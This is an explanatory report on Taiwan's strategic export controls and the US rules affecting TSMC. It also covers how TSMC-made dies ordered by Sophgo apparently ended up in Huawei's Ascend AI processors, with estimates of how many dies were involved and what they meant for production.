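# Taiwan's export controls on Huawei and SMIC, and the TSMC chips that reached Huawei

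## How Taiwan licenses strategic exports and how US rules reach Taiwanese factories

Taiwan's Ministry of Economic Affairs licenses exports of goods with military or other strategic uses, officially called strategic high-tech commodities (SHTC), under the Foreign Trade Act. The ministry also keeps an entity list of foreign companies, organisations and people to whom Taiwanese firms may not export SHTC without approval. In June 2025 it added two of China's leading technology companies, Huawei and SMIC. Eight months earlier, the public had learnt that Huawei's Ascend processors, which train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models, contained chips made by the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, although TSMC had stopped supplying Huawei in 2020.

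TSMC had stopped supplying Huawei because of American law. Taiwan's own rules did not single out Huawei at the time, and very few of the things a Taiwanese firm might sell to China could lead to a prison sentence.

### The three companies and how a foundry works

Huawei Technologies, of Shenzhen, makes telecommunications equipment, smartphones and computing hardware, and designs many of its own chips through a subsidiary, HiSilicon. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) is the world's largest contract chipmaker, and its customers include Apple and Nvidia. It made chips for Huawei until 2020, according to Liu's *Taiwan puts companies behind China’s AI ambitions on export control list*. After losing TSMC as a supplier, Huawei turned to Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), of Shanghai, mainland China's largest contract chipmaker. SMIC made the advanced chips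 in Huawei's Mate 60 phone of 2023.

TSMC and SMIC are foundries, which manufacture chips that other companies have designed. The designer sends a finished layout, and the foundry reproduces it many times on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon usually 300 millimetres across. Machines deposit a film on the wafer and coat it with a light-sensitive chemical called photoresist. A lithography machine projects the pattern onto the resist, and other machines develop the resist and etch away whatever it does not protect. Further machines implant ions to change how the silicon conducts, heat the wafer, polish it flat, wash it and dry it. The cycle repeats dozens of times to build up the layers. Saws then cut the wafer into dies, each with one copy of the design. A simple chip holds one die in its package, and an AI processor may combine several.

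A process node is a generation of this manufacturing technology, with a name such as "7-nanometre". The number no longer measures any particular feature of the chip, but a smaller number still means more transistors in the same area and usually more computation for the same electricity.

### Which exports need a permit

Article 13 of the Ministry of Economic Affairs' *Foreign Trade Act* (2019) is the core of the Taiwanese system. It bars anyone from exporting strategic high-tech commodities (SHTC) without authorisation, and it requires exporters to declare the intended use and end user truthfully and to get permission before changing either. Certain SHTC bound for a "restricted area", a destination that the ministry has designated under the Act, also need a permit to transit a Taiwanese port or be stored in a bonded warehouse.

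The Act leaves the lists of goods and restricted areas to the ministry, which sets them by public announcement and can therefore widen the controls without going back to parliament. At a parliamentary hearing in November 2026, the law professor Ching-Fu Lin argued that the ministry could use such an announcement to close the gap in its controls on chips for China, as 呂 reports in *管制晶片走私中國 應增加罰則並管制軟體*.

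The ministry's announcement, *戰略性高科技貨品種類、特定戰略性高科技貨品種類及輸出管制地區* (2022), sets out three ways goods can become SHTC. First, they may appear on a control list. There were five lists: one for dual-use goods and technology (civilian products with military applications), one for military goods, and one each for sensitive exports to North Korea, Iran and Russia. Second, they may be imports for which the exporting country's government demanded a Taiwanese certificate. Third, unlisted goods qualify if their end use or end user has a possible connection to nuclear, biological, chemical, missile or similar weapons. Export lawyers call this last provision a catch-all.

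Taiwan bases its dual-use list on the guidelines of the four groups of states that coordinate export controls, though it belongs to none of them (the Australia Group for chemical and biological goods, the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the Missile Technology Control Regime, and the Wassenaar Arrangement for conventional arms and dual-use goods). In 2009 it adopted the European Union's dual-use and military lists, according to *Taiwan Export Control Information* from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces US export controls. Categories that the United States creates on its own do not enter Taiwan's list automatically. Lin told the November hearing that the list had no counterpart to 3A090, the US code for advanced computing chips, so AI chips had no entry of their own.

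Because of the catch-all, the approval requirement is not limited to controlled items, a point on which press reports of the June 2025 listing differ. Business Recorder's *Taiwan adds Chinese tech champions to export control list* reported that Taiwanese companies would need approval before exporting "any products" to Huawei and SMIC, and AP's *Taiwan adds China's Huawei and SMIC to export control list* (2025) referred to goods in general. MLex's *Taiwan includes Huawei, SMIC on strategic high-tech export-control list* (2025), a summary of the official statement, confined the requirement to "controlled items". If only those items were covered, a Taiwanese firm could sell Huawei a power supply or a cheap memory chip without approval.

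Under the text of the announcement, a product on no control list becomes an SHTC when the buyer is a listed entity, and Article 13 then requires a permit to export it. The ministry's catch-all lists several circumstances, any one of which is enough. The first is that the foreign party is on Taiwan's entity list or that officials have specifically warned the exporter about it. The rest are warning signs in the deal: a buyer who will not say what the product is for, a specification beyond the technical level of the importing country, a refusal of routine installation or training, or a freight forwarder as the final consignee. Both versions in the press are correct but incomplete, because exporters need approval only for SHTC, and that category includes anything they sell to a listed buyer.

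By definition, the catch-all applies when the buyer is on the entity list, with no separate finding about weapons, so it can cover even a phone component for Huawei. The trade bureau's training slides, 經濟部國際貿易局's *戰略性高科技貨品(Strategic High-Tech Commodities, SHTC)輸出入規定暨實務* (2018), also place the entity list inside the catch-all. A more recent guide for companies, EY's *安永稅務焦點* (2026), treats the goods, the counterparty and the use as alternative grounds for control, though it says such exports "may" need a permit.

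It is less certain that the controls cover services. In its description of the dataset *List of entities for the export of strategic high-tech goods*, the government says companies should also consult the list before they accept payments from foreign export-control clients or service those clients' products. But the Act is about goods, and Lin thought that it does not cover software and intangible technology, and that the ministry may exceed its authority by controlling them through the multilateral lists.

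### What the exporter files and who checks it

The Ministry of Economic Affairs delegates the daily licensing work to its International Trade Administration. Under the ministry's *Regulations Governing the Export and Import of Strategic High-tech Commodities* (2023), an exporter files an application form, the transaction documents and a document on the end use. The end-use document can be a certificate from the importing country's government or a written assurance from the foreign importer or end user itself.

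A permit normally lasts six months and can cover several shipments. It can last two years if the destination belongs to all four international control groups, or if the exporter has shipped SHTC to the same importer outside the restricted areas at least five times in the past six months. Companies with an approved internal compliance programme can get a three-year permit covering many buyers and countries. Consignments worth less than NT$150,000 (about US$5,000) to non-restricted destinations need no end-use assurance.

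Review time depends on the buyer. An ordinary case takes three working days, according to an official flowchart, *戰略性高科技貨品(SHTC)輸出許可證審查作業流程圖* (2024). More agencies take part if the foreign party is on the entity list or a separate watch list, or if officials have other doubts about it. The authority responsible for the type of product has ten working days to judge whether the declared use fits the goods. Taiwan's offices abroad, or other agencies, have fifteen to look into the buyer and the end user. The International Trade Administration then collects these opinions and those of an American unit that helps with the checks, and assesses whether the export carries a risk of weapons proliferation. Disputed cases go to an inter-agency meeting. Exports to a listed party therefore face a slower and more suspicious review, but the law does not ban them outright.

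The American unit is one sign of how closely Taiwan's officials work with Washington's. Taiwan also joined a US State Department programme on export control and border security in 2007, and the programme has since helped fund training for Taiwanese officials in licensing, enforcement and interception, as 白, 陳 and colleagues (2024) describe in *無形技術移轉暨滴水不漏管制工作坊*.

Exporters must ship goods and clear them through customs in accordance with the permit, and the ministry entrusts customs with detaining SHTC that break the transit rule. After the goods leave, the main safeguard is paperwork. Exporters keep their records for five years, and officials can demand documents on where the goods eventually went. Those documents are only as reliable as the information the foreign buyer chose to disclose. EY says, based on its work with clients, that a company relying on a single declaration of use will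 often fail to identify the real end user when goods pass through several distributors or a third country.

One update added 279 names, from Pakistan, Iran, China and elsewhere, to Taiwan's entity list and brought the total above 10,800, according to WorldECR's *Taiwan adds 279 entities to export control list targeting arms proliferation*. By November 2026 the total was above 11,660, according to the ministry's figure in 聯合新聞網's *出口管制擬升級*.

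### Prison for some destinations, fines for the rest

The penalty for exporting without a permit depends on where the goods go. If they go to a restricted area, the penalty under Article 27 of the Act is up to five years in prison, short-term detention, a fine of up to NT$3 million (roughly US$100,000), or both prison and a fine. An employer faces the same fine when an employee commits the offence in the course of business. Prosecutors have used the Act against companies as well as individuals. In one case, Taiwan's High Court (臺灣高等法院) dismissed appeals by both the prosecutors and GIGAIPC, a subsidiary of the computer maker Gigabyte, and held that the firm had a duty to train its staff in export compliance and to check their work.

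Article 27-2 applies to every other destination, and its penalties are administrative rather than criminal. The trade agency may fine the exporter between NT$60,000 and NT$3 million, suspend its imports and exports for a month to a year, or cancel its registration as a trader. Suspension could hurt a company that depends on exports far more than the fine, although Article 31 still lets the company complete transactions that predate the suspension, once the agency has verified them.

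The restricted areas are Iran, Iraq, North Korea, Sudan, Syria and mainland China. Russia is not among them, although it has a control list of its own. And mainland China is a restricted area only for twelve kinds of equipment for making semiconductor wafers:

- chemical mechanical polishers, cleaning equipment and dryers
- photoresist coaters, developers and strippers
- lithography machines and etchers
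- deposition equipment, ion implanters and rapid thermal processors
- electron microscopes

These are the machines for nearly every step of a foundry's production line. They don't include the chips the line produces or the key materials it uses, as 許 (2026) notes in *立院公聽會討論修貿易法 防堵高階晶片輸出中國*. All other SHTC for mainland China fall under the rules for non-restricted areas.

When legislators asked in June 2026 why only these twelve were restricted, the head of the International Trade Administration answered that the purpose had been to protect the competitive advantage of Taiwanese industry, according to 聯合新聞網's *AI晶片輸中管制加嚴 經長：已著手修法會盡快處理*. Weapons had little to do with the selection. Chung Chia-pin, the legislator who had raised the question, explained that Taiwanese firms used to send chips to China for assembly into products for the American market, so they needed that trade to continue. But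 they did not want Chinese rivals to learn advanced wafer manufacturing, so the state restricted the machines. The result looks backwards as AI policy, because shipping a wafer-cleaning machine to Shanghai without a permit risks prison, while shipping a finished AI processor there risks at most a fine and the loss of the right to trade.

The same reasoning applies to the penalty for an unlicensed sale to a listed company in China. Taiwan's entity list determines whether the exporter needs a permit, but not whether the destination is a restricted area.

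| Shipment without a permit | Why it needs one | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Etcher to any buyer in mainland China | One of the twelve kinds of equipment | Article 27: up to five years in prison |
| Chip on the dual-use list to an unlisted Chinese firm | Control list | Article 27-2: fine, suspension or loss of registration |
| Chip on no control list to Huawei in China, since June 2025 | Catch-all, because the buyer is listed | Article 27-2, as above |
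| Chip on no control list to an unlisted Chinese firm, with no warning signs | It needs none | None |
| Chip on no control list to a listed buyer in Iran | Catch-all, because the buyer is listed | Article 27: up to five years in prison |

The listing changed little about the criminal law on sales to SMIC, which needs the twelve kinds of machine, because selling it an etcher without a permit was already an offence. The listing also required exporters to apply for a permit before selling chips to Huawei, with an administrative penalty for failing to do so. The Straits Times' *Taiwan to curb AI chip exports to China* reported that unauthorised exports of AI chips to China were still not a crime in Taiwan in October 2026, when the economy minister announced plans to make them one.

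### The American rules that stopped TSMC

In September 2020, Taiwan had no rule requiring TSMC even to apply for a licence on the grounds that the buyer was Huawei. Huawei was not on Taiwan's entity list, mainland China was not a restricted area for chips, and no Taiwanese authority told TSMC to stop supplying Huawei. TSMC's obligation to stop came from two US legal instruments in combination.

The first was the US Entity List, which is separate from Taiwan's own. It names foreign parties, and anyone, American or foreign, needs a licence from BIS to send them items "subject to" the US export regulations. BIS added Huawei in May 2019, and American suppliers needed licences from then on, but chips made in Taiwan were not obviously subject to the regulations. US-origin goods are subject to them wherever they are. Foreign-made goods are also subject if controlled American content exceeds a set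 share of their value, generally 25 per cent for goods going to China. TSMC concluded that it could keep supplying Huawei under that test, and it did so for another year.

The second was the foreign direct product rule (FDPR), which bases US jurisdiction on how a product was made rather than on what it contains. The idea is decades old, but in May 2020 BIS wrote a version aimed at Huawei. For a foundry, it worked as follows.

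1. The foundry's plant, or a major component of it such as a production tool, is itself the direct product of certain US technology or software. Any advanced foundry meets this condition, because it depends on machines from American makers such as Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA.
2. In that plant the foundry makes a chip to a design from Huawei or one of its listed affiliates, such as HiSilicon.
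3. The foundry knows that the chip is going to Huawei or a listed affiliate.
4. The chip is then subject to US regulations, and the foundry needs a BIS licence to ship it, even if the wafer never leaves Asia and no American takes part in the sale.

BIS allowed wafers already in production on 15 May 2020 to go to Huawei for another 120 days, until 14 September. TSMC took no new orders from Huawei after the rule appeared, and in July it told investors that it did not plan to ship to Huawei after 14 September. In August BIS extended the rule to chips designed by anyone, as long as the foundry knew that Huawei was a party to the transaction or that the chip would go into a Huawei product.

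TSMC obeyed BIS, a foreign regulator, because it cannot run its plants without American machines, spare parts and maintenance, all of which BIS can block. A US civil penalty for an export violation can also reach twice the value of the transaction, which on a large chip order is many times the NT$3 million maximum under Taiwan's Foreign Trade Act.

In October 2022 the United States added controls based on the type of chip rather than the buyer. Since then, selling the most powerful AI processors to anyone in China has required a US licence, and BIS extended the FDPR to those made by foreign foundries. Taipei Times' *Taiwan mulls curbs on AI chip exports to China* (2026) describes the aim as preventing Beijing from gaining a military edge with advanced Nvidia hardware.

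For less powerful chips, the Huawei rule still depended on what the foundry knew. The US regulations define "knowledge" to include awareness of a high probability, so a foundry cannot protect itself by ignoring obvious signs. But if a Chinese design company that was not on any list ordered a chip in its own name and described it as below the 2022 thresholds, TSMC could generally fill the order without a licence unless it had reason to think the dies were for Huawei.

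## How TSMC-made dies came to be in Huawei's Ascend processors

Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, was not on the US Entity List in 2024, and it bought chips from TSMC in its own name. That October, press reports identified it as the customer whose dies had been found in Huawei's Ascend 910B, an AI processor for data centres. Sophgo denied any dealings with Huawei. There is strong evidence that TSMC made the dies and that Huawei obtained them, but the evidence for how they reached Huawei is much weaker because nearly all of it comes from anonymous sources.

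### Sophgo and its order at TSMC

Sophgo designs AI chips and other processors and has ties to Bitmain, a maker of cryptocurrency mining equipment, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC halts Ascend 910B shipments*. Bitmain is also a TSMC customer. The company and its co-founder denied any involvement in the affair, according to TheEnergyMag's *Bitmain, Co-Founder Deny Involvement in Reported US Probe on Huawei* (2024). Nothing about the publicly reported connection between Sophgo and Bitmain points to Huawei.

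Li calls Sophgo a TSMC client in *Unveiling Sophgo*, a commentary for the Taiwanese trade paper DIGITIMES. Sophgo's own conduct supports this. When reports appeared that TSMC had cut it off, Sophgo did not deny them, as it could easily have done if it had no orders there. It said it had sent TSMC a detailed investigation report to clear its name.

Accounts differ slightly on how closely the chips Sophgo ordered resembled Huawei's. Two people told Reuters that they matched the one in the Ascend 910B. Two people told The Information, a technology news site, that the US Commerce Department and TSMC had found that Sophgo's chips "had designs similar to" those of Huawei's AI chips, as quoted by TheEnergyMag. A match would mean that Sophgo had sent TSMC Huawei's layout or something very close to it. There could be a more innocent explanation if the designs were only similar, since AI chips from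 different companies often share an overall arrangement of computing blocks and memory connections.

TSMC could compare the die from Huawei's processor with the layouts its customers had sent, so it was well placed to identify a match. But neither TSMC nor the Commerce Department published such a comparison in October 2024, and the evidence for the match comes from those anonymous accounts.

### What TechInsights found in the 910B

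TechInsights, a research firm in Ottawa, takes electronic products apart and sells the results to subscribers. According to Asia Times, its report of 9 October 2024 identified the Ascend 910B on an Atlas 300T A2, a Huawei card for training AI models. The finding that TSMC had made the processor became public two weeks later, in Bloomberg's *Huawei Technologies' Latest AI Processors Were Made by TSMC* (2024). Bloomberg's anonymous sources were familiar with the teardown and spoke of at least one device. Until then the trade press had credited the 910B to SMIC, as Tom's Hardware did in the headline of *Huawei's homegrown AI chip examined*.

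In such a teardown, technicians open the processor's package, separate the dies and photograph them. They then strip a die layer by layer and cut through it to view the transistors and wiring from the side with an electron microscope. Each foundry's process has characteristic materials and dimensions, such as transistor spacing, memory cell size and metal layer thickness, which analysts compare with those of dies whose maker they already know. TechInsights' *Featured Report Analysis* describes similar work on the original Ascend 910, which Huawei launched in 2019. The firm identified the process as TSMC's N7+, a version of its 7-nanometre technology, and examined the metal layers, memory cells and manufacturing cost.

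Dating a die is less exact. A die may carry the year of its design, and its package often carries a code for the week of assembly. The foundry made the wafer between those dates, possibly long before assembly. The year the foundry introduced the process, if known, also sets an earliest date for the wafer.

A teardown can't show who ordered the dies, who paid for them or how many companies handled them afterwards. It also covers only the units examined, so finding a TSMC die in one 910B doesn't rule out that SMIC made the dies in many others.

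The evidence that TSMC made the 910B's die has grown stronger since Bloomberg first reported it from an anonymous account of a private report. TechInsights (2025) confirmed in August 2025 that it had analysed the 910B's package and die the year before, though its notice did not name the foundry. Notebookcheck reports that TSMC then responded to a teardown of the newer Ascend 910C by saying the die was the same one "analyzed by this organization in October 2024". This supports the original finding, because TSMC would hardly have made that comparison if the die had come from another foundry.

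### From Sophgo's order to Huawei's processor

TSMC stopped shipping to one customer in mid-October 2024 after it realised that chips it had made for that customer were in Huawei products, according to an unnamed person with direct knowledge of the matter cited in Bloomberg's *TSMC cuts off client after discovering chips sent to Huawei*. The public did not yet know who the customer was. The Korea Times (2024) noted that the customer's relationship with Huawei was unclear, and that the dies TechInsights had found might not have come through the same customer. Suspicion spread widely enough that Alchip, a Taiwanese company that helps others design chips, issued a categorical denial, according to Li.

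Reports naming Sophgo appeared within days. heise online's *Mystery surrounding TSMC chips in Huawei accelerators* summarised them as alleging that Sophgo had ordered the chips and passed them on to Huawei. But TheEnergyMag points out that The Information's report did not confirm that Sophgo supplied Huawei directly after receiving the chips from TSMC.

Unnamed industry sources described a likely route, in which a third party ordered the chips and had them shipped to China for final packaging, according to TrendForce's *Huawei's Proxy Tactics for Advanced Chips Expose New U.S. Sanctions Loophole* (2024). TrendForce was relaying a Taiwanese news site, so its account is at least two steps away from anyone who saw a shipment. The route is plausible because China has a large packaging industry, but no shipping record, invoice or contract in these accounts shows a transfer from Sophgo to Huawei.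 That transfer is an inference from the reported match and the die's presence in Huawei's product.

If the die Sophgo ordered from TSMC exactly matched the one in Huawei's processor, it is reasonable to infer that someone gave Sophgo the design before it placed the order, or used Sophgo's TSMC account to submit it. Huawei could have bought ordinary Sophgo chips through a distributor without Sophgo's knowledge, but those chips would not have contained Huawei's design.

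Sophgo denied all of this in a statement of 27 October 2024, saying it had "never been engaged in any direct or indirect business relationship with Huawei" (Sun, 2024, *Sophgo Responds to U.S. Chip Export Restrictions, Denies Business Ties with Huawei*). It added that the Commerce Department's investigation had nothing to do with Sophgo or its product. Because the denial covers indirect dealings as well as direct ones, it conflicts with the anonymous accounts.

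Some technical writers also doubted that a proxy could have fooled TSMC, but the proxy needed to order only the computing die, not the whole processor. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's latest AI processors were allegedly made by TSMC* called it impossible to sneak so complex a processor past the foundry under another company's name. heise online's *Surprise* similarly said that nobody could order such chips without TSMC realising what it was producing. Both describe the original Ascend 910 as a large assembly of a computing die, a separate input/output die and four stacks of memory. Huawei's suppliers in China could later package the computing die with memory from elsewhere. A layout shows a foundry what a chip looks like, but not necessarily who designed it. The scheme was therefore possible, even if TSMC should have become suspicious.

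The teardowns are no longer the only evidence that Huawei had the dies. A Taiwanese official, also unnamed, acknowledged to the New York Times that the chips "ended up in the hands of Huawei". The quotation appears in *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. CSIS refers to "shell companies" in the plural, which allows for intermediaries other than Sophgo. The term does not suit Sophgo very well, since it had its own products and business.

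### The 910C and the theory of old stock

The Ascend 910C succeeded the 910B as Huawei's leading AI processor and holds two of the 910B's computing dies in one package. In October 2025, Bloomberg's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025) reported, this time based on a statement from TechInsights, that the company had found TSMC dies in multiple samples of the 910C. The samples also contained an older generation of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) from the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix. HBM consists of stacked memory dies placed right beside the computing dies, and it supplies them with data much faster than ordinary memory can.

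SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, had made a broader claim six months earlier. *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025) said that the US government, TechInsights and others had obtained samples of both models, that every sample used TSMC dies, and that TSMC had made the vast majority of the dies. The samples make it unlikely that TSMC dies were rare, but nobody has said how many samples there were or whether they came from different production batches.

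Huawei's explanation left open another possibility, that TSMC had made the dies before the 2020 cut-off. The Korea Times quotes Huawei as saying it had not produced any chips through TSMC since the American rule aimed at it took effect. If that was true, any TSMC die in a Huawei product had to predate the rule. heise online thought this less absurd than it might sound. Huawei reportedly stockpiled chips worth billions of euros in 2020, and at the end of 2023 it released a laptop, the Qingyun L540, with a processor that TSMC had made in 2020.

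The stockpiling theory explains the laptop better than it explains the Ascend. Die photographs published by Tom's Hardware show that the 910B has fewer cores than the 2019 910 and differs from it in other ways, so stockpiled 910 dies could not have supplied it. Huawei might have finished the new design and had TSMC make it just before the deadline, but then it would have had to leave a huge number of the dies unused for years. According to CSIS, the 2020 rules left Huawei unable to meet demand for its AI chips, which is hard to reconcile with its having two million spare dies in storage.

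The timing of TSMC's response is stronger evidence that the dies in Huawei's processors did not all date from 2020. TSMC was still supplying a customer in October 2024, when it halted that customer's shipments. If all the dies had dated from 2020, TSMC would have had no reason to connect them with a current customer. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks computing power, therefore dates Huawei's purchase through Sophgo to 2024.

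TSMC's reply to the 910C teardown may have caused some of the confusion. TSMC said that the processor did not contain "a more recently manufactured die or more advanced technology" than the die TechInsights had analysed in October 2024. It was denying that Huawei had obtained newer chips after that discovery, not claiming that the dies were made before 2020. The dies were old stock by the time TechInsights opened the 910C, but the evidence suggests they came from the Sophgo orders. A teardown of a few samples can't rule out that some older dies are mixed in.

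In SemiAnalysis's *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) wrote in September 2025 that they believed TSMC was also making Huawei's networking switches through shell companies, and that Huawei had obtained a data-centre processor made on TSMC's 5-nanometre technology. They gave no confirmation of the kind that exists for the Ascend dies. The April article had also mentioned a rumour, which it reported as unverified, that wafers were still reaching Huawei through a third party.

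### How many dies, and at what price

Two estimates of the number of dies appeared in early 2025. Government officials told CSIS that TSMC had made more than 2 million Ascend 910B dies and that Huawei had all of them. CSIS qualified this with "if true". Patel and colleagues put the number at 2.9 million and said that Huawei had bought about $500 million worth of 7-nanometre wafers through Sophgo. They named no outside source for either figure.

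The dollar figure implies a price per die:

$500 million ÷ 2.9 million = about $172

At two dies per processor, each 910C would contain about $345 worth of TSMC silicon.

| | CSIS | Patel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Dies from TSMC | More than 2 million | About 2.9 million |
| Total paid | Not given | About $500 million |
| Implied price per die | – | About $172 |
| Most 910Cs possible, at two dies each | 1 million | 1.45 million |
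| 910Cs left if 75 per cent survive packaging | 750,000 | About 1.09 million |

The last row uses a rate from CSIS, whose industry sources said that roughly three quarters of 910Cs worked after packaging. Joining two large dies and several memory stacks in one package creates many chances for a fault, and a single fault can waste all the parts.

CSIS calculates that about 80 dies of this size, 666 square millimetres, fit on a 300-millimetre wafer. If every die worked, 2.9 million dies would need about 36,000 wafers, which works out to nearly $14,000 per wafer. Some dies on each wafer fail, so Huawei's intermediary would have needed more wafers, at a lower price each for the same total. The price per working die would still be $172 if the 2.9 million counts only working dies, which the article does not specify.

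Other estimates are closer to the higher figure. The analyst Lennart Heim also estimated about 3 million dies, enough for 1.4 to 1.5 million 910Cs, according to 3DTested's *China's chip champions ramp up production of AI accelerators at domestic fabs*. *The H20 Problem*, from the Institute for Progress (IFP), another Washington think tank, mentions more than three million, but that figure covers dies that TSMC made for Chinese firms' AI work in general, some of which may not have gone to Huawei. It is also unclear how independent these estimates are. "More than 2 million" is consistent with 2.9 million, so the safest reading is that Huawei received at least 2 million dies and perhaps a million more.

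### How much memory Huawei had to go with them

Each 910C needs eight stacks of HBM and each 910B needs four. Patel and colleagues estimated that Huawei had stockpiled 13 million stacks before American restrictions on HBM took effect at the end of 2024, enough for about 1.6 million 910Cs. If that is right, Huawei would run out of dies before it ran out of HBM.

The same article divides the 2.9 million dies between 800,000 910Bs and 1.05 million 910Cs, which uses every die and allows for no losses in packaging. It would also take 11.6 million of the 13 million stacks of HBM, and Huawei may not have had them all. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues described the 13 million as China's total, and Epoch AI assumes that 80 per cent, or 10.4 million, went to Huawei. That would be enough for 1.3 million 910Cs if Huawei used it for nothing else, compared with the 1.45 million that the higher die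 estimate allows. The dies and the HBM would therefore have supplied roughly similar numbers of processors, and small changes in the assumptions determine which would run out first.

### What the dies added to Huawei's output

Huawei's alternative was to have SMIC make the same dies, but SMIC was struggling to produce them. A source told CSIS that in early 2025 only about 20 per cent of the 910B dies on an SMIC wafer, or 16 out of 80, were fully functional. At that rate SMIC would have needed 125,000 wafers to produce 2 million good dies, and about 181,000 to produce 2.9 million. Its 7-nanometre line was making about 20,000 wafers a month. Matching the TSMC dies would therefore have taken the entire line between six and nine months, leaving no capacity for the processors in Huawei's phones. The Financial Times reported a yield of about 40 per cent, which would halve those times, but CSIS's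 industry sources disputed that figure.

The number of TSMC dies also looks large compared with the number of processors Huawei shipped. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascend units in 2024, mostly 910Bs, and would ship 805,000 in 2025, including 653,000 910Cs. Those units would contain about 2 million dies in total, or somewhat more if many of the 2024 units were 910Cs. If 25 per cent of dies were lost in packaging, Huawei would have needed at least 2.6 million. On the higher estimate, TSMC's dies alone could have covered nearly all of Huawei's production for those two years.

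The TSMC-made dies probably mattered more in 2024 than in 2025. SemiAnalysis calls the stock a "die bank" and says that Huawei's output would have been much lower without it. But in the same article, it says that by 2025 TSMC's and SMIC's dies together were more than enough, and that HBM supply was limiting production. With memory as the limit, more dies would not have let Huawei make more processors. The stock gave Huawei time while SMIC increased its production, and SemiAnalysis expected SMIC to have enough capacity for the Ascend line by the end of 2025.

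DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reportedly found that a 910C delivers about 60 per cent of the performance of Nvidia's H100 when running a finished model, though it is unattractive for training new ones. If packaging yielded 750,000 910Cs, they would roughly equal 450,000 H100s for running models. CSIS compares the stock with the roughly one million H20s, weaker chips designed for the Chinese market, that Nvidia reportedly sold there in 2024. Huawei's software was less mature than Nvidia's, so its processors were probably less useful in practice than these comparisons suggest.

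### What remained in 2026

In September 2025, Patel and colleagues expected the TSMC dies to run out within nine months, or by about June 2026. In its 2026 estimates, Epoch AI similarly says that Huawei used up much of its stock of foreign dies and memory in 2025, and it models the rest as spent in 2026. Neither had access to Huawei's inventory, so these are projections from estimated purchases and production.

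Epoch's production figures allow a rough estimate of how many TSMC dies Huawei had left at the start of 2026. Assuming a packaging yield of 80 per cent, making about 300,000 910Bs and 610,000 910Cs in late 2024 and 2025 would have taken 1.9 million dies. If all of them came from TSMC, about 1 million would remain on SemiAnalysis's estimate of the total, and little more than 100,000 on CSIS's minimum. The remainder would be smaller if Huawei also used dies earlier in 2024, and larger if SMIC supplied some of the dies.

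Epoch expects Huawei to make 1.5 million Ascend processors in 2026. About 430,000 of them would be 910Cs, an estimate based on the memory still available, not on a count of dies. The other 1.07 million would be variants of the newer Ascend 950, whose computing dies SMIC makes. SMIC's share of the processors would therefore be at least 71 per cent, and higher if it also made some of the dies in the 910Cs. The 910Cs would provide a larger share of the year's computing power than of its processors, nearly two fifths, because Epoch rates a 950 at about half an H100.

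Half of the 1.5 million are a version of the 950 that probably replaces HBM with slower memory that China can make in quantity. This helps to explain why Epoch's total is so much higher than SemiAnalysis's forecast that Huawei would not reach a million in 2026 without more foreign HBM. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* also gives a target of about 750,000 for this version and says that demand would exceed it. The 910C had sold out in China by late August 2026, according to *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China* (Liang, 2026). The cause could be an exhausted stock of dies, a shortage of memory or simply strong demand.

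Losing TSMC also seems to have influenced the design of the new processor, the 950. It has two computing dies of about 400 square millimetres each, while the 910C has two of about 665. Defects are scattered across a wafer, so a smaller die is more likely to avoid them, an advantage that matters most at a foundry that produces many defects. Epoch AI thinks Huawei probably chose smaller dies for this reason once it could no longer count on TSMC to make the large ones.

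## What TSMC, Taipei and Washington did after the discovery

In October 2024 TSMC said that it had contacted the US Commerce Department on its own initiative and was "not aware of TSMC being the subject of any investigation at this time", according to TechNode. It had already stopped shipping to Sophgo, and press accounts said that it had also informed Taiwan's government. The Commerce Department reportedly went on to investigate TSMC itself. It had announced no penalty by August 2026. In the two years after the discovery, BIS twice rewrote the rules on what a foundry must establish about its customers.

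### TSMC's other customers

TSMC also dropped customers other than Sophgo. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on China, wrote in an August 2026 letter that TSMC had "cut ties with other firms over similar concerns" (House Select Committee on China, 2026). He did not name the firms, but one was probably PowerAIR, a Singapore company. According to press reports in January 2025, TSMC stopped doing business with PowerAIR after reviewing its own customers. A foundry can drop a customer on suspicion alone, so this is not evidence that PowerAIR supplied Huawei.

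TSMC told investors in its 2024 annual report that its place in the supply chain limits what it can learn about the final use and users of its chips. The US Bureau of Industry and Security accepted part of that argument in its rule for foundries, *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). It wrote that a contract may forbid the foundry to analyse a customer's confidential design file, and that even with the file it can be hard to work out how powerful the chip will be. If another company packages the dies, the foundry may never see the finished product.

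TSMC knew how large each die was and which process it was made with. A 7-nanometre die of 666 square millimetres is several times the size of a phone processor, and few products apart from AI, graphics and server chips need so much silicon. TSMC therefore had good reason to ask Sophgo what the die was for, but Sophgo could have answered truthfully that it designed AI chips. It was harder for TSMC to determine whether this chip exceeded the American performance thresholds, and it depended heavily on what Sophgo told it.

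### What Taiwan could have charged

Taipei had very little to charge TSMC with under the Foreign Trade Act, because neither Huawei nor Sophgo was on Taiwan's entity list in 2024 and mainland China was not a restricted area for chips. Even a manager who had knowingly sold the dies to Huawei would therefore not have faced prison under Article 27.

To impose an administrative fine, the trade agency would have had to show that the dies were SHTC. The dual-use list had no entry for AI chips, so the agency would have needed to fit the dies under another entry or use the catch-all. A large 7-nanometre die bound for China in 2024 arguably matched one of the catch-all's warning signs, a specification beyond the importing country's technical level. But by that reasoning, TSMC would have needed permits for much of what it made for Chinese designers.

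Even if the agency had won that argument, the maximum fine was NT$3 million, about 0.02 per cent of the estimated $500 million that Sophgo's orders were worth. Suspending TSMC's exports or cancelling its registration would have hurt the company badly, but it would also have hurt TSMC's customers around the world and Taiwan's economy, so the threat was not very credible.

Sophgo was even harder to punish, because the Act penalizes exporters and Sophgo was the foreign buyer. If Sophgo misdescribed the chips, it did so to TSMC rather than to the ministry. And if the dies were not SHTC, TSMC did not have to file an end-use declaration with the ministry, so there was no false declaration to punish either.

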